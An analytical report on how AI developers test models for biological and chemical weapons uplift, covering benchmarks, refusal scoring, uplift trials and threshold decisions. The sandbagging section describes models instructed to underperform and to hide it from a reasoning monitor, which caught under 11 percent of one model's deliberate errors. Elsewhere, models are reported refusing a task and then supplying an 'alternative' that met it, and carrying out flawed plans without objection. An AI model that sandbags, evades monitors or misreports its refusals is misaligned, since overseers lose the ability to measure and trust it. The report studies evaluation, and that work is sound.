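OpenAI's tests for its "biological and chemical" category cover only biology. OpenAI says it prioritizes biology because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category.

Anthropic's system cards also contain much less on chemistry. The company did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming on Opus 5, although it monitors for chemical risks and blocks some content about chemical weapons. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, two experts with a background in chemical weapons defence did chemical red-teaming on that model. The Opus 5 card includes an organic chemistry test, but Anthropic lists it with the model's ordinary scientific abilities, not with its weapons tests.

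Virology scores aren't good evidence about chemistry, even though it is reasonable to give priority to the larger danger. A model could be poor at diagnosing failed cell cultures but very good at planning a chemical synthesis. Karnofsky also thought more people could probably make a chemical weapon than a biological one, which suggests a novice would have less to learn. If a model did badly on the biology tests, the chemical half of the threshold would be almost untested. This gap matters less for current models, because their biology results already lead developers to apply safeguards that also cover chemistry.

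### Errors in the scores

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best work out of it. Trying to do this is called elicitation, and it can include better prompts, further training, more software tools and more time. Karnofsky wants it done by people with experience in elicitation who have enough time and resources. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone even for expert researchers who know these systems well. SecureBio had only a week with the versions of GPT-5.5 it tested, whereas a determined user can keep experimenting for as long as the model is available.

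Refusals can also hide ability, as Astra's result on the 60 tacit knowledge questions shows. Astra scored 63.3 percent, or 38 correct answers. OpenAI's adjusted score of 90 percent corresponds to 54, which means that Astra refused or avoided a full answer on 16 questions. If it had answered those 16 as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86 percent and passed the experts' mark of 80. Random guesses on those 16 would have brought its score to only 70 percent.

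OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model, but this makes a model that refuses more often look more capable. OpenAI therefore attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to the model's safety training. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, largely avoids the problem. Anthropic includes such a version in its biology tests, and OpenAI uses one in areas relevant to its Critical threshold where it has trained its models to refuse.

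Outside testers don't always get a helpful-only version. GPT-5.5 refused so many of SecureBio's protein design tasks that the remaining answers supported few conclusions. On one task, it stated a refusal in every run but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements, so scoring each refusal as zero would have missed that help.

Memorisation makes a model look more capable than it is. If a test's questions and answers have appeared online, the model may have seen them in training and may still fail on a slightly different problem. Developers therefore keep some tests private. OpenAI has never published its tacit knowledge questions. Scientists wrote TroubleshootingBench from procedures they had used themselves, and changed several steps if a procedure came from a publication. The Dyno tasks also use unpublished sequences.

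A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on WMDP, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A separate AI system monitored the models' written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret.

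The experiment shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when asked to, but not that it does so unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 during internal use found no sandbagging. But such monitoring is weak evidence if a model is good at concealment, and a drop of 16 points would turn a pass into a fail on some of these tests. For now, the risk mainly affects tests that models still fail, such as those for Critical, because a model that has scored above the experts has already shown its ability.

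### What remains when models pass

OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench because models may have saturated them. Counting refusals as wrong, Astra answered fewer than half of the TroubleshootingBench questions correctly, so saturation does not require a score near 100 percent. Some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have disputed answers, so a better model might gain little on them. On the VCT, about 40 percent of the marks remain, but a model has already outscored every expert in the comparison, so comparing later models with those experts is no longer useful.

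New tests can replace old ones for a while. OpenAI is retiring two of its three earlier tests for the Critical threshold and adding three based on unpublished experiments. A small trial by Anthropic suggests that longer projects may reveal more. In the trial, Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one.

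Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5, which Anthropic ran twice, produced 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Yet Opus 5 had the higher VCT score, 59 percent to 56, and matched or beat Mythos 5 on most of the other automated biology tests. Three runs are too few to measure the size of the difference, but they show that short tests can rank two models in the wrong order for work that takes a day.

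For known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI have largely accepted Karnofsky's advice about what to do when test results are no longer reassuring. They act as a precaution, without claiming that the scores prove a model is dangerous. Mueller and Donoughe, whose organisation wrote several of the tests, say it is still unclear how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

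## Whether advice leads to success in the laboratory

A test score measures the quality of a model's answers. Uplift trials measure whether people do better with those answers than a comparison group without them. Most trials cover only one part of the work, so their results are hard to interpret without understanding how the parts combine.

### How the stages combine

An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds. Anterola and colleagues write this out for cyberattacks, and the same arithmetic applies to weapons:

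**chance of success = chance at stage 1 × chance at stage 2 × chance at stage 3 × …**

The estimated chance of passing each stage has to be conditional on success at the earlier stages. People who get through a hard stage tend to be more skilled, so they are more likely to get through the next one. Suppose half of all attackers could pass every stage and the other half could pass none. Two stages would then each have a pass rate of 50 percent, and multiplying those rates would give 25 percent. The true share who pass both is 50 percent, because everyone who passes the first stage also passes the second.

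The table uses invented figures for an attempt with five stages.

| Stage | Without a model | With better planning | With better planning and laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a workable plan | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get materials and equipment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Produce the agent in a laboratory | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Prepare enough of it in usable form | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Release it effectively | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
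| **Whole attempt** | **0.001** | **0.0045** | **0.0225** |

Without a model, 0.1 percent of attempts succeed. A model that turned almost everyone into a good planner would raise this to 0.45 percent. If it also made success in the laboratory five times as likely, the rate would reach 2.25 percent, still well below Karnofsky's illustrative 10 percent.

Help with one stage can at most guarantee that stage succeeds. In the example, perfect planning advice could multiply the overall chance of success by at most five, because planning already succeeded one time in five, while perfect laboratory advice could multiply it by ten. A model's skill at planning is therefore weak evidence about the overall danger unless one also knows how often people fail at the other stages.

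Multiplying the chances of success at each stage underestimates an attacker's overall chance if there is more than one way to complete a stage. Suppose one production method works 10 percent of the time, and someone who fails with it can switch to another that also works 10 percent of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 percent, which nearly doubles the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for the different ways into a computer network.

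Five independent tries, each with a 10 percent chance of success, give a 41 percent chance of at least one success. Real tries aren't independent, since a misunderstanding that ruins one will probably ruin the next. But a good adviser could make another failure less likely by explaining what went wrong or suggesting an easier method.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

How much a model can improve success in the laboratory depends largely on tacit knowledge. Anthropic describes two kinds in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). One is skill that people struggle to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. The other is received wisdom, such as a step that everyone in a laboratory knows but nobody has added to an experiment's written instructions.

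Sceptics argue that published papers disclosed much of the theory long ago and that the difficulty of handling the materials stops amateurs. If so, a model that explains the theory better does little to help them.

Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway, but a release that went as planned could have killed hundreds and perhaps thousands, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the sect had not worked out where and how to release the agent. So a group with money and a working chemical process can still fail badly at a later stage.

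However, the same failure suggests that advice might have helped, because choosing where and how to act is partly a planning problem. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that people understand this operational side of weapons development less well than the laboratory side, which most tests concentrate on. The subway attack used a chemical, so it is only indirect evidence about the skill needed to work with a virus.

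Sceptics also point out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks are extremely rare, and the deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This is good evidence that few people with the skill want to use it in an attack, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people who already want to attack acquired the skill.

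Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who study biosecurity, disagree and argue that models can convey much of this skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises a similar analysis, according to which people overstate the tacit barriers and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from synthetic DNA. But even if the instructions are accurate, only a trial with novices can show whether a novice could carry them out.

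Much of the disagreement is about how much tacit knowledge can be put into words. Know-how that researchers share with one another may be missing from the protocol but present in a thesis or an online forum, and a model trained on those texts could pass it on. Visual judgement is harder to convey, though a novice can send the model a photograph and ask about it, while manual skill comes only from practice.

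Robots could also do some of the handling. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs that made a robot assemble DNA correctly. This helps only people who have such a robot, but it means that a lack of manual skill may not always be a barrier.

### Trials of written plans

The early studies found little uplift. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on written tasks about creating a biological threat, and compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. It raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students. In a study that the think tank RAND published the same year, teams planned attacks with or without a language model. Their plans did not differ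 significantly in viability, though the models' refusals hampered the teams that had one.

Both studies concern models that developers have long since replaced. They are useful mainly for showing that the uplift in later studies is new.

Anthropic got a different result with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group used the internet, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. The groups were small, with eight to ten people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

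The UK government's AI Security Institute studied a narrower task. Non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, either with leading models or with the internet alone. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the odds of writing a feasible protocol as 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, which are successes divided by failures, so it does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10 percent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would imply that about 34 percent of the group with a model did. If half the internet group had, it would imply about 82 percent. The institute does not give the underlying rates alongside the ratio, so readers can't tell how common success was.

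The study with the widest range of tasks is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). It tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, including the VCT. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and each typically completed one long task, either with models or without them. Participants working with models could consult several and compare their answers. The time limit for the most involved tasks was 13 hours.

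Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a large effect of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without, while experts scored 22.2 percent.

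Novices using models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models also often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent and novices using models scored 25.3 percent, so the novices missed much of the help available.

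Participants also had trouble recognising wrong answers. When they reported complete confidence, those with models were right only about 45 percent of the time, and those without models roughly 35 percent. A confident mistake that would lose one mark on a written test can set laboratory work back by weeks.

Models gave no benefit in one set of tasks, a long virology exercise in which participants scored 53.4 percent with models and 58.2 percent without. Participants received the published paper that the exercise was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it, a task that models do well. The evidence is weak because the organisers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. Still, the result fits the idea that much of the uplift in written tests comes from finding the right information quickly.

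### Experts using a 2026 model

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or defence. The biologists had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

Twelve participants used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, and their protocols contained 4.3 critical failures on average. Ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six who had only the internet wrote significantly worse protocols than the Mythos group. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures.

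In five more runs, the model worked alone with extra software tools and averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do by itself, although the groups were too small to be sure.

Every one of these protocols would fail if followed exactly. But a capable biologist might notice an error halfway through and correct it, so a protocol with four errors may be carried out with fewer. On the other hand, Anthropic says that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

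Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. In some cases the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. This is a serious flaw when the user is a novice, because novices have more unworkable ideas and are less able to recognize them.

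### Trials at the bench

Laboratory trials cost far more than written ones, and most have been tiny. In 2024, Anthropic gave eight people laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with the internet alone. It saw no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic thought this suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many assume, but acknowledged that the tasks were fairly basic.

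*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to make bacteria produce a small protein, with help from either an AI reasoning model or the internet alone. The results slightly favoured the group with the model but were not statistically significant.

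The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and describes no comparison group, so readers can't tell how many novices would have succeeded without the model. Heavier users could also have succeeded more often because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments.

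By far the largest public trial is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate systems that block harmful requests and answers.

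Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one of a kind used in gene therapy. The first task was a preliminary exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three were the core tasks, in which participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble two pieces of DNA, and produce the virus. The fifth task was to measure RNA.

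Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out which supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people with models (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference was not statistically significant.

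Models seemed to help more with individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive), 68.8 percent of participants succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7 versus 62.5 percent. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

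Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in an additional analysis after the trial. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped modestly, but they may have made no difference or slightly reduced success, and a threefold gain is unlikely.

The trial provides no evidence that small gains compound across tasks. If they did, a gain of 1.42 on each of three tasks would come to nearly 2.9, but the same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 for completing the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

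### Why paper and laboratory results differ

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures directly across such different studies. Part of the gap comes from the use of different units. The cell culture result is a success rate 1.25 times as high, which would be about 1.8 if expressed as an odds ratio, like the figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues. Some of the gap remains even in matching units, since accuracy on the computer-based tasks more than tripled.

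The comparison groups also had different opportunities to learn without a model. Someone answering a written question has to find the right source in the time allowed. In the laboratory trial, the internet group had eight weeks to search, watch demonstrations and learn from failed attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling techniques are easier to show than to describe. If a model's main advantage is speed, a long trial will show less of it than a short one, unless the work takes so long that people run out of time.

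Success in the laboratory also required several things to go right. A person can copy a correct written answer from a model without understanding it, but a novice at the bench has to turn an answer into a working experiment and notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested incorrect sequences and supplies for the DNA assembly task. People with models ordered their materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones at about the same rate.

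Some participants made poor use of the models. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image, and heavier use did not clearly predict success in cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, confidence in the models fell among participants with access and rose among those without it. More practised users might have got better results, although everyone in the trial had received four hours of training in using language models.

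The trial's results don't fully support either side of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Cell culture was supposed to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone, which counts against the sceptics. But most people failed at DNA assembly and virus production even with a model's help, so good written guidance does not seem to be enough. Long procedures with many places to go wrong seem to have been a greater obstacle than poor manual skill.

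### What a null result can still show

A null result may mean that the effect is absent or that the trial was too small to detect it. Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates, and with the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the core sequence is consistent with a rise in the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent, which would matter a great deal in a weapons programme.

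Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by the organisation that ran the trial, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect". The raw counts support this better than the ratio does. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) predicted that 27 percent of the model group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core sequence. That would have been about 21 of the 77 people with models, but only four finished. The predicted ratio of 2.25, however, lies within the confidence interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but may or may not have been wrong about how much models helped. Their forecasts concerned a laboratory trial, not the risk of an attack.

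About 95 percent of novices with access to the best models of mid-2025 failed to complete the core sequence, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory, the materials and a simplified version of the DNA work. An attacker would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, and then complete the later stages. If the participants resemble the imagined attacker, models of that generation probably fell short of Karnofsky's 10 percent.

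But that condition may not hold. Karnofsky's attacker has six months, while participants in the trial had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study at home. A determined person could work longer, and a group could divide the tasks. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The average participant's results may therefore be a poor indication of how much a model would help the most dangerous user.

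Participants in the trial's AI group could use o3, which had already outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took the VCT, but they did no better than the internet group on the core sequence. Anyone who infers from a high test score that a model can guide novices through laboratory work has to explain this 2025 result.

The results of Hong and colleagues are much weaker evidence about later models than about the ones tested. Some of the failures in DNA assembly began with wrong answers from the model, which a better model could correct without any change in the user's manual skill. Hong and colleagues mention that newer systems with specialised biological training make fewer such errors, and they caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

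Such a trial also takes so long that its results describe older models. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, whom the trial had not studied. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill, but it has continued to release new models in the meantime.

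## Deciding that a model has crossed the threshold

Before releasing a model, a developer uses test scores, specialists' opinions and small trials of written plans to decide whether it needs the safeguards. This evidence often conflicts, and the developer rarely has a laboratory trial of the model. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have usually applied the safeguards without concluding that the model has reached the threshold.

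### From test results to a decision

Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, including one without refusal training. It then considers the trend across versions as well as the results for the version it plans to release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it may skip uplift trials and other expensive work for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its conclusion.

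The decision also includes a margin. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's May 2025 policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. What counts as sufficiently far is a matter of judgement, whereas the 2023 policy set the margin as a multiple of computing power, which anyone could calculate.

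At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and collect comments from colleagues. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside testers supply some of the evidence at both companies, but the people who decide work for the company that wants to release the model.

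If Anthropic decides the safeguards are necessary, it activates them before releasing the model. Smaller models often go through a shorter procedure. If a more capable model has already fallen short of a threshold, Anthropic concludes that a weaker one does too.

### Two burdens of proof

An official can demand proof that a model is dangerous before applying safeguards, or demand proof that it isn't before leaving them off. If the evidence is mixed, these two rules lead to opposite decisions.

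GPT-6 Astra reached the human mark on two of OpenAI's four tests for High if refusals count as wrong answers, and on three if they count as correct. No published laboratory trial has tested Astra with novices, and the large trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for people attempting the core sequence of tasks.

Two officials could both read Astra's results correctly and still disagree about whether to apply the safeguards. One who wants proof of danger would release Astra without them, because neither the two passes on written tests nor the laboratory trial shows that a novice could make a weapon. One who wants proof of safety would apply them, because the laboratory trial concerned older models, Astra beats most experts at troubleshooting, and its refusals may hide further ability.

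A simple calculation helps to choose between the rules. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, *C* the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless model, and *H* the net harm from leaving them off a dangerous one. Safeguards are worth applying if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

**p > C ÷ (C + H)**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the official should act once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 50 percent. If leaving the safeguards off a dangerous model is 20 times worse than putting them on a safe one, the official should act at just under 5 percent. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the second case seems much more realistic, so it makes sense to require proof of safety. The calculation assumes that the safeguards work, and nobody knows *p* or *H* with much precision. Still, it shows why a developer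 can reasonably act on a danger it thinks is unlikely.

OpenAI has since released a model that lets outsiders check whether refusals lowered Astra's score. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved life-science organisations, has the same weights as Astra but answers more biology questions. With refusals counted as wrong, it scored 78.3 percent on the 60 tacit knowledge questions, against Astra's 63.3 percent. A good deal of Astra's apparent weakness on this test therefore came from refusals.

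GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 percent, or 47 correct answers, one fewer than the 48 needed to match the human mark of 80 percent. Counting refusals as correct raises its score to 85 percent, so whether it reaches the mark on this test depends on how one counts refusals. OpenAI kept the model at High, partly because the adjusted scores exceed the marks on three of the four tests.

### Decisions about known weapons

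Anthropic began preparing the ASL-3 safeguards before any of its models needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, did not require them but expected that a later model might.

That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for it but said it had not yet determined whether the model's capabilities required them. Anthropic later explained that performance on the tests had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific background. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

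Anthropic also gave a practical reason for activating the safeguards early. It could develop and refine them before it was sure they were necessary, and relax them if further tests showed that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold.

OpenAI made the same kind of decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as High for biological and chemical risk, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

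Since then the precaution has become routine. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, and treated all three as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It updated two of them the following month and again treated both as High (*GPT-5.6 August Updates*). High originally marked an unusual level of danger, but OpenAI now applies it to inexpensive everyday models as well as its flagship.

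Google DeepMind has a separate alert level below its threshold. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert level, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold. In November 2025 it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached CBRN uplift level 1. It considered the model's information accurate and occasionally usable, but thought too little of it was new or complete to help the imagined attacker significantly. An alert level lets a company record a warning before it knows whether a model has reached the threshold. It also makes the second judgement, whether the alert was a false alarm, more important.

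A developer can declare a threshold reached when it thinks the evidence is strong enough. In its system card for Astra, for example, OpenAI calls the model its first "to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability". The firmer wording may reflect better evidence, since a tester can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in.

### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

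In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of vetted partners. The company treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It said its past decisions and the model's general strength would have led it to do so unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary.

CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, was much harder to judge. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are compatible because a model crosses CB-2 only if it can replace a scarce specialist, and it can speed up an expert team without doing that.

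The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

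Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the advantage would have been without it. There were also only six teams, and non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five by chance alone.

Red-teaming gave similar results. Several experts said the model had supplied work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. Specialists rated its help in chemistry higher than the typical rating in biology. In a separate trial, seven chemists with PhDs who used the model did significantly better than a comparison group of three chemists with only the internet. Because the groups were so small, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

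Other results were evidence that the model had not crossed CB-2. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also tended to accept whatever approach the user proposed, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because models usually perform worse in ordinary work than in well-defined tests.

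These weaknesses are good evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace a leading specialist through the whole process, which the wording of CB-2 requires. But Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It placed the model "near the border" of the threshold and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. An official who wanted proof of safety would have found it hard to rule out CB-2.

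Anthropic therefore seems to have used different burdens of proof for its two thresholds. It presumed that the CB-1 capability was present unless strong evidence showed otherwise, while for CB-2 it weighed the evidence and decided that the capability was absent. The difference may be justified, since safeguards against novel weapons restrict legitimate research much more and, by the calculation above, greater restrictions justify waiting for stronger evidence. However, CB-2 also concerns worse weapons, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence, and Anthropic does not explain how it balanced the two.

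The company had an incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed CB-2. It acknowledged that a determined state could have a significant chance of accessing the unsafeguarded model, for example by stealing the weights, so declaring the threshold crossed would have drawn attention to a weakness it had not yet fixed. There is no sign that this influenced the decision, but it makes the reliance on a small, partly subjective body of evidence more uncomfortable.

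Anthropic acted as though the danger was partly real. It restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology and planned to give vetted scientists fuller access through Mythos 5. It estimated that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons was low, but higher than for any earlier model.

### Mythos 5.1 and its outside review

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and again judged that the model did not cross CB-2. It repeated the crop exercise with two specialist teams and three non-specialist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which group. So few teams took part that the results of the two exercises are consistent with either a modest advantage for specialists or none.

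Experts also scored the model's help with catastrophic scenarios on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. The red-teamers found that the new model shared the weaknesses of Mythos 5 and also sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of scientific papers, a mistake that only someone who knows the field is likely to catch.

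Anthropic acknowledged that most participants used an earlier version without refusal training, and it suspects the weaknesses were worse in that version than in the released model. It still considered the results relevant but said this problem modestly reduced its confidence.

A group of outside reviewers read the published evidence and agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

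They objected that the decision depended on the opinions of very few experts, possibly fewer than ten in total and only three for chemistry. If one of the two favourable chemists had agreed with the third, the median chemistry rating would have dropped from the level of a knowledgeable specialist to no help at all. More experts would not remove the subjectivity, but they would make it easier to tell an unusual opinion from a real disagreement about the model.

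The reviewers also suspected that the RNA design test did not draw out the model's full ability. People had two to three hours for the task. The model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Based on the costs of expert labour and of running the model, they estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

Another Anthropic result partly supports this complaint. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight graded attempts by an earlier model to learn from. Several conditions changed at once, so the improvement may have come from the examples rather than the larger budget. A higher score probably would not have changed the decision, because Mythos 5.1 had already passed the first of Anthropic's two marks on this test. The company ruled out CB-2 because of the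 model's weak ideas and poor judgement, which the RNA test barely measures. Weak elicitation would matter far more if it also affected the experts' conversations with the model.

Their most serious criticism was that Anthropic reported no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. Another organisation helped to run the crop exercise and independent experts graded it, but no outside body saw the full evidence and published its own conclusion. METR had done external testing of the model's ability to automate AI research. OpenAI, by contrast, had let SecureBio test GPT-5.6 Sol for biological risks before release, as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes.

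The reviewers proposed giving an outside assessor the unpublished data and a chance to ask questions, then letting it state its conclusion publicly. SecureBio had already done something similar for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports. An outside review seems more useful than another set of test scores, because the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the evidence. The reviewers also wanted new automated tests for CB-2. They knew of none that Anthropic had added since May, and long exercises with human experts may become impractical as new models come out faster.

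### Newer models and inherited judgements

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 on tests for novel weapons and had the same weaknesses, so Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic then applied that conclusion to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is less capable. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, the company ran only automated tests in this area.

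Inherited judgements avoid wasting time on a full expert trial for every small model. But an error in the original judgement carries over to every judgement based on it. The method also requires a reliable ranking of models, but Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test despite being much weaker overall.

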